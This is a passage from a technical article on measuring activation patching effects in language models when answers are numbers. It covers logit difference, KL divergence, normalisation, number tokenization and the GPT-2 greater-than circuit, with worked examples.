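# Measuring activation patching effects when a language model's answer is a number

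## Activation patching and how language models write numbers

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one text and saves some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to its answer. The researcher then runs the model on a second text and overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the output for the first text, the overwritten part carries information about what differs between the two texts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

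Researchers developed the usual measures of "moves towards" on tasks where the answer is a word, such as a city or the name of a person in a story. These measures compare one right word with one wrong word. They suit numbers badly because several numbers may be right, the model may write a single number in several pieces, and a wrong number may be off by one or by a thousand.

### Three runs of an addition problem

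In activation patching, the clean prompt might be "41 + 25 =", whose answer is 66. The corrupted prompt is the same problem with the key information changed, such as "41 + 32 =", whose answer is 73.

1. In the source run, the model processes "41 + 25 =" and the researcher saves one activation, say the state after layer 10 at the position of "25".
2. In the receiving run, the model processes "41 + 32 =" and the researcher records the output, which favours 73.
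3. In the patched run, the model processes "41 + 32 =" again, but the saved state replaces the one at the position of "32", and the later layers compute from there.

If the patched run favours 66, the saved state was enough to carry the second operand. If it still favours 73, the later layers got the operand from somewhere else. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the operand is at each stage. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the same three runs with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

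The researcher can overwrite large or small parts of the model's activations. The largest common choice is the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Smaller choices include the output of a single attention head, which moves information between positions, or of an MLP layer, which transforms the vector at one position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components.

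The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Both prompts above are additions that start with 41, so patching between them shows where the model distinguishes 25 from 32. It does not reveal the components that register the plus sign, because those do the same thing in both runs. Corrupting the prompt to "41 − 25 =" would help find them. Some studies instead corrupt the operands by adding random noise to their internal representation. Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a replacement is available, because noise may push the network into states it never met in training and does not provide a specific wrong answer, such as 73, for comparison.

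### Turning the output into a score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* shows the string "tiktoken is great!" becoming six of them. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. Logits have no fixed zero: adding 1 to all of them changes nothing. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. With z for the logit of a token,

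$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logit difference is the logit of one answer token minus that of another, here logit(66) − logit(73). The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels, so the logit difference equals the difference of their log-probabilities. A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a value of 5 means 66 is about 148 times as likely as 73.

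Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output and needs no chosen answers. For a reference distribution P and another distribution Q it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as Q assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under P. Patching studies often use the clean run's distribution as P.

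A raw change in any of these quantities is hard to compare across prompts, because some pairs of prompts start further apart than others. The usual remedy is to divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{receiving}}{\text{source} - \text{receiving}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that the patched run scores the same as the source run. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1. *Test, then Route* (2026), which traces how models carry out conditional rules given in the prompt, applies the formula to logit differences. It calls the source run the "donor" and the receiving run the "base".

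What goes into it matters a lot, as an example shows. Suppose the logit difference between 66 and 73 is −3 in the receiving run, 5 in the source run and 1 in the patched run, and that all other tokens together have a tenth of the probability in all three runs.

| | Logit difference | Probability of 66 | KL divergence from the source run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run | −3 | 0.043 | 2.69 |
| Patched run | 1 | 0.658 | 0.25 |
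| Source run | 5 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Normalised effect | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The measured effect of the same patch on the same model is half, nearly three quarters or nine tenths, depending on the metric, and all three figures are calculated correctly. They differ because probability rises steeply around the point where 66 overtakes 73 and flattens afterwards, while KL divergence mostly reflects that 66 is no longer improbable in the patched run.

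### Which run receives the patch

The example copies a clean activation into a corrupted run and looks for recovery. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) likewise patches activations from clean questions in Hindi and Malayalam into runs on reworded ones to see whether the right answer returns. The "noisy-to-clean" procedure in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) does the reverse. It copies activations from a different example into the run under test and measures how far performance falls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patches three small open models in both directions.

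The sign of a raw score flips when the direction of patching is reversed. In the table, copying from clean to corrupted raised the logit difference by 4. Suppose the reverse patch, from the corrupted prompt "41 + 32 =" into the clean prompt "41 + 25 =", lowers it from 5 to 3. The raw change is −2, so a negative number marks a component that helps with the task. The normalised effect is still positive, (3 − 5) / (−3 − 5) = 0.25, because the source and receiving runs have swapped. But a study that fixes the clean run at 1 and the corrupted run at 0 for both directions would report 0.75 for the same measurement. Readers need to check which convention each paper uses before comparing their figures.

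Heimersheim and Nanda call clean-to-corrupted patching "denoising" and say that it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while corrupted-to-clean patching, or "noising", tests whether the activation is necessary. For example, a corrupted prompt might change both operands, and a late component might add two numbers, each supplied by a different earlier component. Restoring one of the earlier components does not bring back 66, because the other still supplies a wrong operand. Corrupting either one in the clean run does destroy the answer, so only noising finds them. When two components do the same job and each can stand in for the other, only denoising finds them, because restoring either is enough and corrupting one changes little.

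### Why logit difference became the usual choice

Both of the standard guides recommend logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting logit difference most where they disagree. Their main argument is that the network's components add their outputs into the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of that stream, so a component that adds 2 to a logit difference adds roughly 2 whatever the other components do. In contrast, raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't change until a patch makes the right answer the model's top choice. They think accuracy is better suited to checking a finished hypothesis than to searching for components.

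Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's also removes effects that don't influence which answer the model chooses. For example, a component that raises the logits of all numbers equally after an equals sign matters for arithmetic, but its effect cancels because it doesn't favor 66 over 73.

The experimental evidence comes largely from Zhang and Nanda. One of their tasks asks GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong. Earlier work had identified two attention heads that push against the right name. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the cut-off for detecting a head was a drop of 0.027. Using probability as the metric missed one of the two heads. With a stronger corruption,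 which brought the right name's probability down to 0.0005, it missed both, while logit difference still detected them. The result is limited, as Zhang and Nanda acknowledge, because the experiments patch only from clean to corrupted runs.

Logit difference is known to give false positives when a patch damages the model. The corrupted run puts most of its probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that merely flattens the output lowers that answer's logit and looks like a recovery. In the addition example, a patch that left 66 and 73 equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and score (0 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.375, even if it carried across no information about 25. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the two logits separately. To guard against this problem, *Test, then Route* counts an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers together still hold at least 0.30 of the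 probability.

All of this assumes one right token and one wrong token. Whether a number can meet that condition depends first on how the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides its digits.

### How tokenizers split numbers

Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. If the tokenizer has no special rule for digits, numerals that are common in the training text become single tokens and the rest split irregularly. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows 127 as one token and 677 as two. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) reports that the GPT-2 and GPT-3 tokenizers split 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

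Most newer tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule, and two rules are common. The first cuts a number into chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, describes GPT-4o's tokenizer this way, and *IGC* (2025) reports the same pattern from tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The second gives each digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models as using this rule, and the developers' own reports, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), state it for those two model families.

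| Scheme | 127 | 2250 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numerals where the vocabulary has them, irregular pieces otherwise | 127 | 22, 50 | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Chunks of up to three digits, from the left | 127 | 225, 0 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 |
| Single digits | 1, 2, 7 | 2, 2, 5, 0 | Qwen, LLM-jp-4, Salamandra |

Researchers can avoid splitting numbers into several tokens by keeping them small. For arithmetic in GPT-J, an older open model, Zhang and Nanda drew the operands of additions and subtractions from 1 to 250, and those of multiplications from 1 to 23, because larger integers split into multiple tokens. With a tokenizer that encodes each digit separately, this approach works only for numbers up to 9. Even with a tokenizer that groups up to three digits per token, an answer can need more tokens than either operand. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* gives the example of 999 +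 111, where each operand is one token but the sum, 1110, takes two.

### Where exact-token metrics fail

An exact-token metric measures only one answer token, or compares one correct token with one wrong token. Probability and logit difference, as used above, are both exact-token metrics. These metrics fail in three ways when the answer is a number.

A prompt may have more than one right answer. After "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", every continuation from 46 to 99 makes sense (researchers call this the greater-than task). A patch that shifts probability from 46 to 80 leaves the answer just as good, but the score falls if it measures only the probability of the token 46.

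An answer may span several tokens. If a patch changes 2250 to 2259 in a model with three-digit chunks, the first token is 225 both times, so a score on that token is zero. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave GPT-3.5 additions of numbers with seven or more digits whose sum was one digit longer than either operand. The model got 8.25% of them right. In nearly all the others, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Those three digits are the whole first token, so a first-token score would have marked almost every answer correct.

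Scoring only a later digit can also mislead. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a patch favoured the intended digit in 42.2% of cases but never produced the complete predicted answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values off bar charts, avoids this problem by summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

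If the right answer is 66, an exact-token metric counts 67 and 900 as equally wrong. Checking the full written answer has the same problem. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) lets the patched model write out its answer and gives 1 if it equals the correct one and 0 otherwise, so a patch that moves the answer from 900 to 67 still scores 0. Shared tokens are also a poor measure of closeness. Under single-digit tokenization, 1000 and 1999 begin with the same token, but 999 and 1000 do not, even though they are one apart. A score that reflects the size of an error has to treat the output as a quantity and measure its distance from the correct answer.

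## Probability mass above a threshold in the greater-than task

When a prompt has many right answers, the simplest solution is to add up their probabilities. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) did this for the greater-than task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured the total probability it put on two-digit endings above 32.

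### The prompts and the excluded years

Each prompt contains one of 120 nouns for things that can last, such as a siege, a marriage or a voyage. It then gives a start year and repeats the century as the beginning of the end year, leaving the model to supply the last two digits. Those two digits must be a single token so that one run of the model gives the probability of every possible answer.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32 but keeps some common numerals whole, including multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century. The model could write "00" after "17", but in ordinary text 1700 is always a single token. A low probability for "00" would therefore reflect the tokenizer rather than the model's ability to compare years. Hanna and colleagues exclude every year that is a single token. They also drop the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that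 every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. This leaves start years ending in 02 to 98.

Their main dataset has 10,000 prompts, each with a random noun and a random start year from the 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. (Their description of the template gives a narrower range of centuries, 11 to 17.)

### Probability difference and cutoff sharpness

Let YY be the last two digits of the start year and p(y) the probability of the two-digit ending y. The main score is the probability difference:

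$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p(y) \; - \sum_{y \le YY} p(y)$$

The score runs from −1, when all the probability is on years that are too early, to 1, when all of it is on years after the start year. The start year counts as wrong, although a war can begin and end in the same year. Tokens that are not two-digit numbers appear in neither sum, so any probability on them keeps the score from reaching −1 or 1.

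The second score compares only the two years on either side of the start year:

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p(YY+1) - p(YY-1)$$

A model that always answers 99 gets a perfect probability difference on every prompt without using the start year, so a second score is needed. The same model's cutoff sharpness is 0 for every start year except 98, where it is 1, so its average over all start years is about 1%.

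GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, and an average cutoff sharpness of 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The low cutoff sharpness is not a sign of poor performance, because a model that spread its probability evenly over the 67 years from 33 to 99 would compare perfectly and still score only 1/67, or 1.5%. To reach 100%, a model would have to answer with the next year every time, which is counting rather than comparing. Hanna and colleagues say that cutoff sharpness has no intrinsic connection to greater-than, and they use it to check that the output depends on the start year.

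In GPT-2's averaged outputs, probability jumps just after the start year, which gives the model its cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Probability then stays high for 15 to 20 years before dropping. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model learned the typical durations of wars and dynasties from its training text. Of the model's top five answers, 98.6% were valid years, and its most likely answer was valid in every case, so accuracy starts at its maximum.

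### Why the corrupted prompts start in 01

For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues change only the last two digits of the start year, replacing them with 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. If a component normally raises the logits of years after the start year, giving it input from the corrupted prompt makes it raise the logits of years after 01. Those include 02 to 32, which are wrong answers to the original prompt, so probability moves to the wrong side of the threshold and the score falls.

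Most other replacement start years would hide some of the effect. If the corrupted prompt used 1750, the component would raise the probabilities of 51 to 99, which are all still later than 32. The probability difference might not fall at all, even if that component did the whole comparison. The ending 01 is the earliest that the tokenizer keeps as a separate token, and no original prompt starts there, so the component can raise the probability of every wrong year from 02 up to the original start year.

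How far the score can fall still depends on the prompt. For a start year of 1702, the corrupted component wrongly favours only one year, 02, but for 1790 it wrongly favours 89 years. Two studies with different mixes of start years can therefore get different average effects for the same component.

Patching in activations from a prompt whose start year is 01 changes how strongly the later layers receive the year, as well as which year they receive. Several attention heads in GPT-2 small move the start year to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Hanna and colleagues found that one of these heads attends only weakly to the start year when it is 01, and they note that this makes the greater-than behaviour less pronounced in patched runs.

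### A small distribution worked by hand

Suppose the start year is 1732 and the model puts 0.9 of its probability on six endings and the other 0.1 on tokens that are not years. The second row shows a possible result of patching one component with its activation from the 01 prompt.

| | 10 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 40 | 60 | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched run | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
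| Patched run | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the unpatched run, the later years have a total probability of 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.85 and the other years have 0.05, so the probability difference is 0.80. The cutoff sharpness is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. In the patched run, the totals are 0.60 and 0.30, so the probability difference is 0.30. The cutoff sharpness is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.

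The patch lowers the probability difference by 0.50. Accuracy doesn't change, because 40 is the most likely answer in both runs. The result of an exact-token metric depends on which token is measured, since the probability of 40 falls by 0.15 and the probability of 33 doesn't change.

### What the score found inside GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues used the probability difference to look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to do the task. They used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. An ordinary patch to an MLP layer affects every later component, whereas path patching sends the corrupted activation along one chosen route and leaves the others clean. For example, the final logits can receive the corrupted output of the MLP in layer 10 while layer 11 still receives the clean output.

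They first patched the direct path from each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers to the logits, using a smaller set of 490 prompts. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 had the largest effects. They then worked backwards from those MLPs to find which components fed into them. The circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the four MLPs. The heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs use it to raise the logits for later years.

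Patching the direct and indirect routes separately gave these falls in performance:

| Component | Direct route to the logits | Indirect route through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has only a direct route, since no later MLP follows it. Most of MLP 8's effect comes from what it supplies to the later MLPs, and an ordinary patch would have merged its direct and indirect effects into one figure. A second method supports this split. Multiplying a component's output by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens the output favours, and MLP 8's output, unlike those of MLPs 9 and 10, doesn't favour the years after the start year as a group. Adding the percentages in the table would be misleading, because the score is bounded and doesn't respond in proportion to each component.

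The whole circuit was tested by running the clean prompt through its connections and the 01 prompt through everything else. The model then had a probability difference of 72.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 8%. A fuller version of the circuit, traced back to the input tokens, scored 71.5% and 10.5%. Both versions had a lower probability difference than the whole model and a higher cutoff sharpness than its 6.0%. Cutoff sharpness also rises when a model moves probability from distant valid years to the year right after the start, so the higher values don't mean that the circuit compares years better than the whole model.

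The paper describes 72.7% as 89.5% of the original performance, but 72.7 / 81.7 is 89.0%, and rounding is too small to explain the discrepancy. The choice of baseline matters more than this discrepancy. A simple ratio uses 0 as the score for complete failure, whereas a normalised effect uses the score of the fully corrupted run. If that run scored −40%, for instance, the circuit would recover (72.7 + 40) / (81.7 + 40) = 92.6% of the gap between the corrupted and original scores.

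The reverse test put the 01 prompt through the circuit and the clean prompt through the rest of the model. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, well below the average of about −2% that a model would get over start years 02 to 98 if it ignored the start year and gave all hundred endings equal probability. The result fits a model that still favours the years soon after a start year, but uses 01 instead of the real one. On most prompts, the years it favours would then be too early.

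In another experiment, Hanna and colleagues removed the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output. The probability difference fell by only 17 points, to 64.7%. This suggests that the years' positions in the orderly sequence they form in the model's internal states explain at most part of how the model compares them.

### Changes that the score misses or exaggerates

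The next table starts from the same unpatched distribution for 1732 and alters it in three ways.

| | 31 | 32 | 33 | 40 | 60 | 99 | Other tokens | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched run | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| All later years moved to 33 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| All later years moved to 99 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
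| Every year halved | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

A patch that turned the second row into the third would change a one-year war into a 67-year war but leave the probability difference at 0.80. Cutoff sharpness would change here because the year 33 is next to the threshold, but it would not change if the patch moved probability from 40 to 99, since neither year is. The probability difference depends only on how much probability is on each side of the threshold, and cutoff sharpness depends only on the probabilities right beside it, so neither measures how far the answer has moved.

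Moving probability from one wrong year to another also leaves the score unchanged. The circuit's attention heads pass the start year to later layers by pushing up that year's logit. With the 01 prompt as input, a head would push up 01 instead of 32. Both are wrong answers, so the switch has little direct effect on the score, even though the head now carries a different number. The effect shows up in the score only after the MLPs use that number to raise the logits of the wrong range of years.

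In the last row, the score has the opposite fault. Halving every year's probability halves the score, even though the years' relative probabilities stay the same. The patch has made the model less likely to write a year without changing how it compares years. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the score is sensitive to off-task output, so they advise choosing prompts that put as much probability as possible on the possible answers.

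A single probability difference also can't show whether the lost probability went to earlier years or to other tokens. A score of 0.80 could mean 0.80 on later years, nothing on earlier years and 0.20 on other tokens, or it could mean 0.90 on later years and 0.10 on earlier ones. The model never picks a wrong year in the first case but does so a tenth of the time in the second. Reporting the three amounts separately removes the ambiguity and requires no extra computation. Scores built from logits or KL divergence treat the lost probability differently.

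A flat output can score well too, if the start year is early. When all hundred endings are equally likely, there are 99 − YY later years and YY + 1 others, so the probability difference is

$$\frac{(99 - YY) - (YY + 1)}{100} = \frac{98 - 2\,YY}{100}$$

If a model spreads its probability evenly over the 100 possible two-digit end years, the probability above the start year minus the remaining probability is 0.78 for a start year of 10 and −0.82 for 90. A patch that wiped out all information about the start year would therefore look almost harmless on early start years and very damaging on late ones. The average difference is near zero only because Hanna and colleagues drew start years from the whole century.

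### Prices, sequences and "less-than" prompts

Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuit on prompts with the same two-digit answers but different wording. One kept the topic ("The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17"), another gave a price range for a luxury good, and a third listed increasing numbers, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17". GPT-2 small had a probability difference of at least 69% on all three.

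With only the original circuit left intact, the model recovered 98.8% of its performance on the reworded year prompt and 88.9% on prices, though an appendix lists both as above 90%. On the number sequences it recovered 67.8%. Adding MLP 7 and two more attention heads raised that to 90.3%, so the sequences seem to use the same circuit with some extra parts.

A threshold is the wrong way to score answers to some other prompts. The sequence "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" has one natural continuation, 05, but GPT-2 often ignored the step of two in such sequences and gave the next number up, here 04. Probability difference would count 04 as correct, and 50 as well. For "1732 is smaller than 17", the model always repeated 32. The smallest correct answer is 33, only one higher, but the score would be close to −1 because the start year counts as wrong.

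The sign of a patching effect needs the most care when the right answer is a smaller number. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be below 32, but GPT-2 small favours years above 32. It makes the same mistake with "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7". Path patching showed that the model uses the greater-than circuit in both cases. Because the circuit pushes the model towards wrong answers, patching it with the 01 prompt improves performance.

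Suppose the patch lowers the usual probability difference from 0.80 to 0.30 in the distribution worked by hand above. A researcher who scores the "less-than" prompt by its own right answers subtracts in the other order and sees a rise from −0.80 to −0.30. The component has done the same thing in both cases, but its effect appears as −0.50 on one prompt and +0.50 on the other. An improvement after patching can therefore indicate a component that is fully active and causing the error. The normalised effect avoids this problem, as it does when the direction of patching is reversed.

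A high score doesn't prove that the model has recognised a comparison. When GPT-2 small was given short lists of random numbers, where any continuation would do, it mostly produced numbers larger than the last one. The tendency faded as the lists grew, and by twenty numbers about half of the continuations were smaller. The greater-than circuit was also responsible for this behaviour. The model appears to produce rising numbers somewhat by default, which happens to give it a high score on the year prompts.

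### Later uses of the score

The greater-than task became a standard test for automated circuit-discovery methods, mostly on GPT-2 small. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) rebuilt the Hanna circuit and measured a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model on the same prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports 0.768 for the earlier circuit, 0.727 for that circuit with most of the MLPs removed, and 0.761 for its own circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports both probability difference and cutoff sharpness.

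Small differences between the scores in these papers could come from sampling alone. The 2023 study used a random sample of 100 prompts. Hanna and colleagues found a standard deviation of 19.3 points, which gives an average over 100 prompts a standard error of about 1.9 points, so 84% and 81.7% are compatible with the same underlying score. Testing two circuits on the same prompts allows a more precise comparison, because the variation between prompts affects both.

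*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) keeps the 01 prompts and the probability difference but uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, 500 for finding a circuit and 500 for testing it. It measures a circuit's "soft faithfulness", which is the circuit's probability difference divided by the full model's, and its "hard faithfulness", which is whether its most likely token matches the full model's. The paper considers hard faithfulness closer to actual behaviour. On this task, soft faithfulness can be perfect while hard faithfulness is zero, for example if the full model's top answer is 40 and the circuit's is 41. Hard faithfulness makes sense if the aim is to reproduce everything the model does, including its predictions of how long wars last. If the aim is to find the comparison itself, hard faithfulness has the exact-token problem, because it penalizes a circuit for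 favouring a different correct year.

Having many right answers may also affect the search for a circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method that recovered the known greater-than circuit less well than an older method did, and suggests that the lack of a single expected output may have made the task harder to learn. Another possible reason is that the known circuit was found using probability difference and 01 prompts, so a method that relies on a different signal could disagree with it without being wrong.

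*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prices instead of years. One prompt gives a table's lowest price as 1165 dollars and leaves the model to finish the highest price, which begins with 11. Any ending above 65 is correct. The corrupted version again changes the lower number's ending to 01. The method compares the gradients that different tasks produce in each part of the model, and in GPT-2 small it placed the year and price tasks in one family. Two attention heads stood out, head 1 in layer 9 and head 7 in layer 10. Only the first belongs to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found. Restricting the model's internal state to the directions associated with this pair raised the logit difference by 0.32 on years and 0.40 on prices, but did not raise it on any of the ten other tasks. This supports the earlier finding that prices and years share mechanisms, though the effect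 is modest and is measured by logit difference rather than probability mass.

The same study also sums probability over non-numeric answers. Its test of subject-verb agreement sums over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs, instead of using "is" to represent every singular verb.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tests greater-than on three newer models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B) and also changes the score. It reports how often the top answer is a later year, and the average logit of later years minus that of earlier years. It excludes years from 1900 to 1999 because all three tokenizers merge them into single tokens. All three models were right on 99.6% of prompts. For each model, Xu replaced the outputs of the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year with average activations. Because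 these replacements are not patches from 01 prompts, the effect sizes aren't comparable with the GPT-2 results.

| Model and heads replaced | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in average logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, five start-year heads | −0.6 | −1.98 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, five start-year heads | −4.6 | −2.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, eight previous-token heads | −6.0 | −2.21 |

In Pythia 1B the same treatment cut accuracy by 68.6 points, while replacing five random heads from the same layers had no effect. In OLMo 1B accuracy barely changed, but the logit gap fell by about two fifths from its original 5.0. Xu concludes that such experiments shouldn't use accuracy as their main measure and that researchers need a margin or a measure of the whole distribution. The OLMoE results support this conclusion more strongly than Xu's interpretation of them suggests. Xu argues that heads attending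 to the previous token matter more to OLMoE's greater-than ability than the start-year heads do. Accuracy supports that ranking, but the logit gap ranks the start-year heads slightly higher.

The original score is hard to apply to other current models because their tokenizers don't split years into two two-digit tokens, the same problem Hanna and colleagues had with 1700. With three-digit chunks, 1732 becomes 173 and 2, so "32" rarely appears as a token after "17". With single-digit tokens, the sum over later years has to cover sequences of tokens.

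## Choosing probability, logits or divergence for a set of valid answers

A researcher can score a set of valid years by adding up their probabilities, by combining their logits, or by using KL divergence to measure how much the whole output distribution has changed. Zhang and Nanda tried all three on the greater-than task and found a different set of attention heads with each.

### Which heads each score finds

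Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 small and 300 prompts, and patched one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. For the corrupted run, they either used the 01 prompts or added random noise to the start year's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input.

Their probability score is the total probability of the years after the start year. It leaves out the subtraction in Hanna's probability difference, but as long as the probability on other tokens stays constant, the two scores rise and fall together. Their logit score adds up the logits of the later years and subtracts those of the earlier ones:

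$$S = \sum_{y > YY} z_y \; - \sum_{y < YY} z_y$$

The paper counts a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations away from the average over all heads. It states this rule for the John and Mary task and seems to use it here too. In the table, 6.9 means head 9 in layer 6.

| Score | Helpful heads, 01 prompts | Harmful heads, 01 prompts | Helpful heads, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed logits | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | none | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
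| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.7 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

With the 01 prompts, all three scores agree on heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Unlike head 10.4, head 6.9 belongs to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand, so the probability score missed a real component.

A head can have an effect and still be missing from the table, because the cut-off depends on the effects of the other heads. If one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a large effect and the rest had almost none, the cut-off would be about 17% of the largest effect, and a head with 15% of that effect would be left out. A score that exaggerates the strongest heads can therefore keep weaker ones out of the table.

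Head 10.7 looks harmful under KL divergence because restoring its clean activation made the output less like the clean run's. The same head works against the correct name in the John and Mary task, and it is one of the two Zhang and colleagues singled out on years and prices. But the KL result doesn't show that the head works against later years, because the divergence would also grow if the head moved probability from one valid year to another.

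Zhang and Nanda describe the results under noise as extremely noisy and out of line with earlier findings. That is fair for summed logits but less so for probability and KL divergence. Hsu and colleagues, in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, list eight heads for the circuit found by hand, one more than the seven described earlier: 5.1, 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Under noise, probability and KL divergence each flag seven heads as helpful, six of which are on the list. With the 01 prompts, no score flags more than four of the eight. Summed logits flag only two of the eight under noise and mark a third, 6.1, as harmful, although the other two scores mark it as helpful. The plots of individual heads are still much more scattered under noise, so the overlap isn't a reason to prefer noise.

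### A flaw in summed logits

Suppose the start year ends in 32 and every ending from 00 to 99 is a single token. There are 67 endings above 32 and 32 below it. Adding a constant c to every logit changes no probability, but it changes the summed-logit score by 67c − 32c = 35c. For any start year,

$$\Delta S = \left[(99 - YY) - YY\right] c = (99 - 2\,YY)\,c$$

The change is 79c for a start year of 10 and −81c for 90, so a head that only raised all logits equally would look helpful on early start years and harmful on late ones.

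Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly because it cancels the effect of components that raise every candidate answer equally. This works with one right token and one wrong token, but not with 67 right tokens and 32 wrong ones. Subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary first would fix this if every token's logit rose equally, but not in the more plausible case where a head raises the logits of all numbers and leaves words unchanged.

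Averaging over prompts removes most of the error if the start years are evenly spread. Over start years from 02 to 98, the average of 99 − 2YY is −1, and the average for a random sample of 300 prompts would typically be within about 3 of that value. A head that raised only the later years by c would add 49c on average, so the false effect would be small compared with a real one. The error is therefore unlikely to explain why summed logits flag 10.4, unless the 300 start years were unbalanced. It matters much more for single prompts and for datasets where most start years are early or most are late.

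Zhang and colleagues avoid the sum by using only two tokens. Their logit difference on this task compares the year right after the start year with 01, and they call it an approximation. The small rises they report for years and prices are in two-token logit differences like this one. For a start year of 32, the score compares 33 with 01, so a component that raised only the logits for years 40 to 99 would not affect it.

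### Mean logits and set log-odds

One repair is to divide each sum by the number of years in it. With n₊ later years and n₋ years at or below the start year, the mean-logit difference is

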